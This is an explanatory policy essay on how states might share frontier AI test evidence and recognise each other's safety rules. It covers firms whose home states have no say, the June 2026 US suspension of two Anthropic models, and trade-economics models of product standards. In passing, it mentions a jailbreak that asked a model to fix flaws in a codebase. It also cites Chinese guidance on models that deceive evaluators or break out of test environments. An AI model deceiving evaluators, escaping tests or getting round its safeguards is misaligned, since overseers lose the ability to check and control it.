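# Coordinating AI Safety Standards Across Borders with Shared Test Evidence When Affected States Have No Seat

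## Frontier AI trade, its rules and its test institutes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models, and people and firms in almost every country use them. Governments increasingly want to know what a model can do before its public release, such as whether it could help a novice make a chemical weapon or break into a power company's network. Some have passed laws about this, others have made voluntary arrangements with developers, and several have set up public institutes that run their own tests.

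A developer that has satisfied one government may have to assess the same model again for another, using a different definition of the risk and a different test. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that basing all the rules on standardised evaluations could lower firms' costs even if the rules still differed and were voluntary in one place and mandatory in another, but it does not estimate the saving. Cheaper compliance would also do little for the many governments that have no part in writing the rules or the tests, even though their companies sell into the regulated markets or depend on the regulated models.

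In a hypothetical case, State A develops a frontier model, and State B imports it and sets its own safety rules. State C has no seat in either process, but one of its developers earns 40% of its revenue in B, and 2,000 of its other firms build on A's model. A is the exporting jurisdiction, the state or union where a developer makes a model and from which it supplies the model abroad. B is the importing jurisdiction, where people buy or use a model made elsewhere. C's developer and the 2,000 other firms are affected but unrepresented firms, because their costs, market access or supply depend on a rule made where their home state has no seat.

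### Where the models come from and how they travel

The United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power behind frontier development, according to National Law Review's July 2026 analysis, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. It cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counts 59 notable model releases from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones, and no more than eight from any other country. The French company Mistral comes closest to being a third source, but its flagship is rated a strong open model, not a frontier one. Estimates of how far China trails depend on the evaluator. US government evaluators put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July they judged another, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model about six months older.

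Customers abroad use most leading American models as an online service. The model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud supplier controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Whoever controls the service can attach conditions to it or end it. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two new models.

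Chinese developers mostly distribute their leading models as downloadable weights, the numerical parameters learned in training that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone has passed one billion downloads. An importing jurisdiction's institute can test such a model without asking permission, but a test of the original is weak evidence about a copy that someone has since retrained.

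A model can also reach buyers inside another firm's product. K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, and the current version of SEA-LION, Singapore's flagship national model, are both built on Qwen. A buyer of either deals with an Emirati or Singaporean supplier and may not think about the Chinese company that made the underlying model. The 2,000 firms in State C are in the same position as these suppliers.

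How a model is supplied affects which rules apply. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that releasing weights may not clearly count as offering such a service.

### Standards, tests and ways of accepting them

A technical standard is a specification or method that a recognised body has agreed and published. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Many written methods for testing frontier models are still at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they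 already know.

A binding rule has legal force. For example, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, shows why the definition needs all three parts. Scale AI made it with the US government's testing centre, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. As a measure of ability, the models were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. They also answered most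 of the questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dangerous, a finding about behaviour and safeguards that a regulator would miss if it received only the accuracy score.

A DualChem score alone does not determine whether a developer has complied with a law. Suppose State B, in the invented case, bars any model that gives novices more than a stated amount of help making toxic chemicals. That amount is a safety threshold, the level of measured capability or estimated risk at which a rule requires action. If a laboratory tests A's model against the threshold and certifies the result, it is doing conformity assessment, which means testing, inspection or certification that shows whether something meets a stated requirement.

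State B then needs some reason to trust the laboratory. Accreditation, an authoritative body's finding that an evaluator is competent to do particular tests, supplies one. A US proposal shows how this might work for AI. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, wants the federal government to accredit private organisations that would work inside frontier laboratories and check their safety practices. She argues that the government cannot verify every model itself.

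Governments can reduce the friction caused by differing rules in several ways. One is harmonisation, in which several jurisdictions adopt the same rule. California and New York have come close to this on one point. Legislators in both states considered requiring developers to hire an outside evaluator but dropped the idea, and under both final laws developers need only disclose whether they used one. The two states needed no agreement to do this, and their laws still differ on other points.

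A jurisdiction grants equivalence when it decides that another jurisdiction's rule, though different, meets its own safety aim well enough. Both keep their existing rules. In the invented case, A might require tests by its own institute while B requires tests by a private laboratory. B could examine A's testing system, find that it catches the same dangers, and admit A's model on that basis, without a matching decision from A.

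Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's test results, certificates or rules. If A and B recognise each other's test results, B accepts A's measurements but still applies its own threshold. If they recognise certificates, B also accepts a laboratory in A certifying that the model meets B's requirement. (Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows foreign assessment bodies of this kind where the EU has an agreement with their home state.) If they recognise rules, B admits any model that A allows on its own market, and B's threshold no longer applies to models from A.

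### What governments now require or request

CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary company commitments, and found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. The frameworks differ in which models and harms they cover. The American state bills focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and they define catastrophe by a high number of deaths or a high dollar amount of damage. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, and smaller models. A developer could therefore have a complete set of test results for California but none on manipulation for the EU.

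The European and state rules also differ on who should do the testing. Illinois requires an outside evaluator and the EU AI Act does not, though the question is also contested within Europe. CSIS's comparison ends in June 2026, so it would not cover later changes to either set of rules.

The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the Director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence. Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according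 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments. This may be the most important unknown for an importing jurisdiction, because its institute cannot plan to test an American model before release if the developer is not free to share it.

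Signatories of a separate White House accord, also voluntary, agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. On 3 December, administration officials met six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to set deadlines. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

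An importing jurisdiction can also get access to a model by negotiating with its developer. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had alarmed American and European officials. A market as large as the EU can expect a developer to negotiate, but State C probably cannot.

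China can require a security assessment and filing before a service launches to the public, and its regulators may inspect training data and algorithms. Zhao points out that no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a Chinese laboratory during development. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 mentions models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is non-binding guidance.

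Two recent developments concern public testing capacity more than developers' duties. New York has opened a state research centre to test frontier systems independently, according to *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026). *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models.

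| Jurisdiction | What it requires or requests on testing | Force | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of models that pose systemic risk assess and reduce those risks; the AI Act does not mandate an outside evaluator | Binding law, with a code of practice | CSIS, June 2026 |
| US federal government | Access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release; accord signatories hire an external auditor | Voluntary | White House, June 2026; CNA, December 2026 |
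| California | Developers assess risks, publish a safety framework and disclose whether they used an outside evaluator | Binding law | CSIS, June 2026 |
| New York | As in California on outside evaluators; incident reports within 72 hours | Binding law | CSIS, June 2026 |
| Illinois | Developers must use an outside evaluator | Binding law | CSIS, June 2026 |
| China | Some providers of public services complete a security assessment and filing before launch | Binding rules; separate guidance on frontier risks | The Indian Express, September 2026 |
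| United Kingdom | AISI tests models and publishes technical guidance | Guidance | Daws, October 2026 |

### The American testing centre and the International Network

The US testing centre, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the centre's tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign systems. Five developers had testing agreements with it before the June order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft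 and xAI.

According to the same page, CAISSI is responsible for representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its measurements may still be accurate, but a foreign regulator who relies on them is relying on a body with a stake in the regulator's decisions, and would want to see the underlying work. That work has become harder to see. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, has no permanent leader, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The story puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre still publishes guidance documents, such as the draft on uplift.

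CAISSI's multilateral work takes place mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They adopted the present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name omits "Safety", as do the names the British and American institutes adopted earlier that year.

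The Network's members exchange methods and have run joint test exercises, but the Network does not set rules or certify models. In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers how to define a test's purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable across evaluations, and approach elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing budget to try to bring out a model's full ability. Two institutes that differ on any of these can get different results from the same model.

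The Network covers 35 countries, counting the EU's member states. India has its own testing institute and China builds frontier models, but neither is a member.

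## Finding out whose firms are affected and which states have a say

The 35 countries in the International Network can at least influence how its members test models. Firms in many more countries sell frontier models, build on them or use them every day. A government that is about to adopt a safety rule, or to restrict exports of a model, can find out whom it will affect by drawing up a table. Each row pairs one decision with one group of firms, and records how much the firms stand to lose and what part their home government has in the decision. (Whether that government deserves a part is a separate question.)

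The decision needs its own column because a state can have a say in one decision but not in another. In the invented case, State B writes the safety rule for its own market, but State A alone decides whether its developer may keep supplying State B.

### Three ways a decision reaches a firm

A developer that sells a model into a regulated market has to meet that market's rule or leave. To judge which it will do, an official should find out what share of its revenue the developer earns there and what compliance would cost. A developer that earns 2% of its revenue in State B might leave rather than pay for a new set of tests, while one that earns 40% there, like State C's developer, will probably pay.

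Other firms build their products on someone else's model, so the official needs to know which model each firm uses and how much of its business depends on that supplier. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) suggests that a firm's own inventory should list each model's source, version, licence, hosting location and owner, plus file hashes, digital fingerprints that identify an exact copy. Few governments could assemble this from trade statistics, because a firm can depend heavily on a foreign model without buying anything. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash told a congressional inquiry that they had paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they run. Product names may not reveal the underlying model either. Jones (2026) reported in *House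 committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and disclosed only later that it had built it on Kimi, a Chinese model. A confidential survey of firms is likely to work better than relying on trade statistics or product names.

A firm can also lose access to a model, whether it builds products on the model or only uses it in the office. The official should record who can cut off the supply, how much notice they must give, and how long the firm would need to switch. A survey should ask how hard it would be to switch for each product, because averages can mislead. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that estimate does not apply to all the models it uses.

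Many firms will appear in more than one row, so nobody should add up the rows to get a total number of firms.

### Recording who has a say

The last column needs only five entries. A state has a vote if its choice counts towards the decision, and a seat if it takes part in the drafting or negotiation without a vote. Observer status lets it follow the meetings and read the papers. A right to comment lets it send a written view on a draft, which the rule-maker may ignore. The fifth is "none", which also covers a state that hears about a decision only after another government has made it.

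Firms sometimes have a say when their governments do not. The EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI drew almost 430 submissions from companies, academics and civil-society groups in late 2024, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A developer in a state with no seat could respond to such a consultation, so the official should record the firm's access separately from the state's.

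The table below covers the invented case, assuming that A's developer supplies its model as an online service. It adds some invented figures on revenue and switching times.

| State (invented) | Decision | Affected firms | What they stand to lose | Their state's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B's safety rule | The frontier developer, which sells into B | 25% of its revenue | Observer status |
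| A | A's export controls | The same developer | The same 25%, plus its other foreign sales | Vote |
| B | B's safety rule | 5,000 firms that build on A's model | The model, if it fails B's rule | Vote |
| B | A's export controls | The same 5,000 firms | Access to the model; 1,000 would need over six months to switch | Right to comment |
| C | B's safety rule | One developer that sells into B | 40% of its revenue | None |
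| C | B's safety rule | 300 firms that sell products built on A's model in B | Their sales in B, if the model fails B's rule | None |
| C | A's export controls | All 2,000 firms that build on A's model | Access to the model; 600 would need over six months to switch | None |

B's officials would probably think first of C's developer, which has to deal with their rule directly. But 600 other firms in C could go half a year or more without a working product if A stopped supplying the model, and nothing B puts in its safety rule would protect them.

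### The June 2026 suspension

The US government made a decision of this kind in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Late that evening it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

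Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it. Anthropic says the letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials described the problem only orally. They were apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Because the order was unpublished, a foreign government could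 not easily check either side's account.

Britain's AISI was one of several bodies that spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. But Anthropic's statement does not mention any foreign government taking part in the decision to suspend the model. An official filling in the table would enter "none known" for every state except the United States, including Britain. The European Commission had confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos only eleven days before the order, but such an agreement can bind only the developer and not its government.

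Anthropic said the recalled product was deployed to hundreds of millions of people but gave no breakdown by country. Some foreign companies depend heavily on Anthropic's Claude models in general, a family that includes both suspended models. For example, Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products on it for banks, healthcare and the public sector. Such a customer might have switched to an older Claude model in June, so its loss would have depended on whether its products needed something that only the suspended models could do.

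Foreign governments' reactions are harder to establish than the order itself. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a working lunch with leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies in France on 17 June, five days into the suspension. The leaders could have raised the matter there, but that is not the same as being consulted. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in an Indian policy newsletter, examined what the US measures meant for access to frontier models and for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without needing another's permission. The law firm Greenberg Traurig soon published a guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which told developers and their customers to consider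 whether they needed controls to check their users' nationality. An American firm with even one foreign engineer would also have to consider this.

The US government restored access at home first. On the Friday before the controls ended, it let some "trusted" domestic organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Foreign customers waited until 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed an export licence any longer. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide again on 1 July, the German broadcaster DW reported.

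The suspension had lasted 18 days, and Fox Business found it unclear what had persuaded officials to lift it. A firm abroad therefore has little basis for judging whether it could happen again. It has some reason to expect similar restrictions, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Conner's October article in Lawfare and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both describe the outcome as de facto licensing. An affected state might seek a remedy under trade law, but trade agreements commonly contain exceptions for national security.

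### American firms that build on Chinese models

The relationship is reversed when American companies build on Chinese models. The Republican chairmen of two committees of the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an inquiry into the practice in April 2026. They published their findings on 20 November, as announced in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Airbnb told them that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Each day the models help handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

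These firms hold their own copies, so Beijing could not cut off their access overnight as Washington did with Fable 5, but it could still stop them from getting better models. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. They add that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. For an open-weight model, the table should therefore record access to future versions separately from access to the present one.

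A more immediate risk for the firms comes from their own government. Smalley's (2026) *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", in effect a list of the AI components in a product. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that federal cybersecurity grants could no longer pay for such models. These are proposals by two chairmen and have no legal force.

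The chairmen base their case partly on the claim that Chinese developers have copied abilities from American models and sell below cost with state support. They also warn that Chinese models may have security flaws that ordinary evaluations miss. But they accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, and that no American developer yet offers the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. A ban would therefore leave the firms worse off, and the bill of materials would help an official estimate by how much.

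The American firms had some voice, since they supplied documents and briefed the committees, which also heard from frontier developers, cybersecurity executives, federal agencies and academics. The foreword's account of the inquiry mentions no Chinese developer and no foreign government. Suppliers in other countries could be affected too. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, reports that Qwen has the largest family of derived models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If Congress wrote a ban that covered derived models, the makers of the Qwen-based K2 Think and SEA-LION could lose American federal business, and the United Arab Emirates and Singapore would be in State C's position.

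### How many states take part

A widely repeated statistic suggests that most states are in State C's position all the time: of the 193 members of the United Nations, seven take part in all the major AI governance initiatives and 118 in none. It comes from United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body, published in September 2024. The experts counted which states had joined seven initiatives outside the UN:

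- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

The seven states in all of them are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are the members of the G7. Because the sample includes the G7's own statement, other countries had almost no chance of being in every one. The count of 118 states in none of them does not have this problem and is a better measure of exclusion. It includes 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none in the Western European and Others group.

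The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, which would have made participation look much wider. It also omits states represented only through the European Union or the African Union. The count is weak evidence of which states influence frontier model rules, because joining a declaration of principles gives a state no say over a safety threshold in California or an export order in Washington.

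The figures are also becoming dated. World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) presented the seven-country figure as current in October 2025, more than a year after the UN published it. ITU reported that India and the African Union, among others, had by then played an active part in the Paris AI summit, though it judged that over 100 countries had no meaningful voice.

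More states can take part in setting technical standards. The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies. Participating members vote on drafts, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists 65 members in one place, 40 of them participating, but elsewhere counts 45 participating members, which would bring the total to 70. More than a third of the members come from developing countries. The plan describes growth of about 10% in a year, so the committee may have grown since the plan was written in September 2024. Even so, well over half of the world's states probably have no vote on the committee.

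### Mistakes to avoid

The easiest mistake is to count only developers, because they are few, employ lobbyists, and are already known to regulators. A list of developers would include one affected firm in State C and miss the other 2,000. In the June case, it would have included only Anthropic.

A seat does not always bring influence, so next to "seat" or "vote" the table should also note whether the state has sent experts or proposed text. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), more than 35 national bodies attended SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026, which is little more than half the 2024 membership. The committee's chair and manager are both American. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed 13 working-group convenor posts in November 2024, of which people from wealthy countries held 11, a Chinese expert one and a South African one. States gain influence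 largely by writing drafts, which takes money and specialists. China leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards, according to an official count quoted in Wang's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026), a report for China's state news agency. Small states can do this too, and Singapore proposed the draft standard for testing generative AI that was before the April meeting.

What a firm wants can also differ from what its country wants. State C's developer might be pleased if A cut off its model, because C's other firms would need a new supplier, but those firms would be badly hurt. C's citizens might prefer B's stricter safety rule to anything their own companies would ask for. The House inquiry found a similar conflict in the United States, where companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap and worked well. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley interviewed, expects such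 companies to ignore security to get a lower initial cost. The chairmen do not speak for the whole country either. An official can ask firms what a rule would cost them, but should ask C's government separately what it wants and record the two answers in different columns.

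## Choosing between common rules, equivalence and accepting each other's tests

State B's officials can now estimate what their safety rule would cost C's developer, but they have little reason of their own to consider that cost. B's users get the protection and a foreign firm pays for it, so B will tend to ask for more safety than it would if it shared the cost. Making B accept C's rule instead can produce the opposite error. Economists have studied both errors in ordinary product standards, such as emission limits for cars. Their results can help B choose among negotiating a common rule, granting equivalence, accepting foreign test results, and keeping its own rule while leaving others to theirs.

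### The invented case in numbers

Let s be the strictness of B's rule, from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest rule under discussion). In invented units of money, B's users gain 100s − 50s² from the rule, so tightening it protects them a great deal at first but hardly at all as s nears 1. C's developer pays 40s to comply. The example leaves out everyone else, including A's developer and C's other firms.

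Making the rule slightly stricter brings the users an extra gain of 100 − 100s, which falls to zero at s = 1. If B counts only its users, it will choose s = 1. An official who counted both sides would stop where the users' extra gain equals the developer's extra cost, which is where 100 − 100s = 40, or s = 0.6. If B has to accept the rule C sets for its own developer, and C ignores harm to B's users, C will choose s = 0.

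| Who chooses (invented case) | Strictness | Users' gain | Developer's cost | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B and C, for their joint benefit | 0.6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| C alone, with B bound to accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's excessive rule is still better than no rule here, but if compliance cost 60s, B would choose the same rule and leave the two countries 10 worse off than with none.

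### What the economic models assume

The best-known comparison of the two errors is Costinot's *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (2008). It contrasts mutual recognition of rules, which the EU uses for trade among its members, with national treatment, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) relies on. Under national treatment, each country sets the rules for its own market but must apply them equally to domestic and foreign firms.

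Costinot's model has two identical countries with one firm each, and both firms sell in both markets. A firm can make a clean version of its product at extra cost, or a dirty version that harms people in the country where it is used. Buyers are indifferent between the versions because one purchase hardly changes the total harm. Costinot expects the same results if buyers cannot tell the versions apart, which is closer to the position of someone buying access to an AI model. Each government cares about its own consumers and firm's profits, and product standards are its only tool.

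At some level of harm, the clean version becomes worth its cost to the two countries together. Under national treatment, governments start to require it below that level because they ignore the foreign firm's lost profits. Under mutual recognition of rules, they wait until the harm is well above that level, because each government ignores the harm its firm does abroad and a lax rule helps the firm export. Costinot concludes that national treatment is the better principle when countries trade many goods that do serious harm.

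The finding of excessive strictness holds up well when the model changes, since it mainly requires that compliance cuts foreign firms' profits. The race to weaker rules is less certain, because it occurs only if governments are willing to sacrifice their own consumers' welfare to raise their firms' profits, which depends on how the firms compete. Costinot notes that the race returns if politics leads governments to favour their firms strongly enough, and a government with a single national AI champion might well do so.

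Two of Costinot's extensions are relevant to frontier models. When entering a market has a large fixed cost, a government can use a strict standard to keep a foreign firm out altogether, which strengthens the case for mutual recognition of rules. When harm crosses borders, each government acting alone ignores the harm to other countries and so sets a looser standard, which offsets some of the excess strictness. For example, someone in B could use a model to attack a hospital's computers in C, so B's rule on cyber risks may not be too strict.

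*The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) starts from different assumptions. Its model has many firms and free entry, so governments have no excess profits to capture. People in the two countries want different things from a product, and a firm's fixed costs rise the more its versions for the two markets differ. If a product harms nobody except perhaps its buyer, the versions firms would choose on their own are best for the two countries together. Governments prevent this outcome by setting awkward standards for imports to drive out foreign firms and attract more production at home. Mutual recognition of rules solves the problem completely, as long as each country may set at least two standards, one suited to home sales and one to exports.

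That solution fails when the product harms other people. Firms then pick whichever permitted standard earns them most, and each government gains by loosening its export standard a little, because foreigners suffer the harm. Grossman and colleagues suggest that governments negotiate standards directly for goods that do severe harm and recognise each other's rules for the rest, with exceptions where a government can prove harm. Even their ideal negotiated standards differ across countries.

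Under different assumptions, Lutz (2003), in *International Coordination of Quality Standards and Vertical Product Differentiation*, found that accepting the rules of the country of origin was the only arrangement that always left both regions better off. Firms in his model compete on quality as well as price, so they have a commercial reason to offer better products. That may describe how well an AI model handles Swahili, but it poorly describes whether the model will help someone make a nerve agent, because the victims are not the customers. For safety thresholds on that kind of harm, the economic models in which products hurt third parties are a better guide, and they give B good reason to refuse to promise unconditional acceptance of C's rules.

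### What a shared test can settle

So far B and C have agreed on the facts. Suppose instead that C's officials think the danger is exaggerated and put the gain to B's users at only 60s − 50s². They calculate a joint best of 0.2, while B's officials still calculate 0.6. Institutes in B and C then test the developer's model together and find that it gives novices more help with dangerous chemistry than C had assumed. C revises its estimate to 90s − 50s², which moves its joint best to 0.5 and cuts the disagreement from 0.4 to 0.1.

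If B's officials also revised their estimate to 90s − 50s², everyone would agree on the facts. But B on its own would choose 0.9 and C would choose 0, while the joint best would be 0.5. The gap between B's choice and the joint best would be 0.4, the same as before any tests. This gap exists because B does not pay the developer's cost of 40, so better evidence about the danger cannot change it. Evidence that compliance was cheaper than C's developer claimed would narrow it.

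The test also raises the bill for C's developer, from 8 to 20 at C's own estimate of the joint best. This gives C's government a motive to find fault with the test, just as B would have a motive to doubt a reassuring one. The two institutes therefore have good reason to agree on the method before either knows the result.

Resolving the conflict over who pays requires a bargain. With the original figures, relaxing B's rule from 1 to 0.6 saves C's developer 16 and costs B's users 8, so both sides would gain if C paid B an amount between 8 and 16. Starting instead from C's preferred rule of 0, a move to 0.6 is worth 42 to B's users and costs the developer 24, so B should pay C. Both bargains end at the same rule, but which government pays depends on which one initially had the right to decide.

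Governments rarely pay each other cash for a safety rule, but they can accept a small loss on one issue in return for a larger gain on another, as the OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016) explains. According to the same paper, the smaller country can be expected to change its rules more, partly because it has less bargaining power. State C is in an even weaker position because, without a seat, it has no opportunity to make an offer.

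### Firms whose government is outside the agreement

If A and B negotiate a rule together, they have reason to count the costs to A's developer as well as the gains to B's users, but neither has any more reason than before to count the costs to C's developer.

Yanase, Kurata and Lin (2024), in *Agreements on product standards in a three-country model of international oligopoly*, extend Costinot's model to this situation, with two members of an agreement and one outsider. They assume that members may hold the outsider's firm to a stricter standard than each other's firms, and justify this assumption by citing exceptions in trade law. When the harm is very small, no agreement changes anything. When it is slightly larger, either kind of agreement leads the members to drop their requirements on everyone's products, and the outsider gains. At higher levels of harm, the members exempt each other's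 firms but keep regulating the outsider's firm, which loses export profits.

The two kinds of agreement differ in how long members exempt their own firms from the strict standard. Under national treatment, members soon apply the standard to their own firms too, and the outsider can compete on equal terms again. Under mutual recognition of rules, members keep the exemption until the harm is considerably greater. The outsider therefore never prefers mutual recognition of rules to national treatment, although the members sometimes do. So C should worry less about how strict A and B are than about whether they apply the same standard to everyone.

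Data on trade in goods suggest something similar. Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found that regional agreements on standards raised trade among the participants but not necessarily with other countries. Harmonisation could reduce outsiders' exports, especially to markets where it had made the standard stricter. In an earlier version of the study, the excluded industrial countries exported more and the excluded developing countries less, possibly because stricter standards are harder for firms in poorer countries to meet. Mutual recognition agreements spread their benefits more evenly, unless they had restrictive rules of origin, which limit the benefits to products from member countries.

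An AI agreement could contain a rule of origin without calling it one. If A and B accepted each other's test results only for models developed in A or B, C's developer would have to repeat tests that its competitors could skip. If they accepted results from any approved laboratory, whoever built the model, C's developer could have its model tested at one of those laboratories and skip the repeat tests too.

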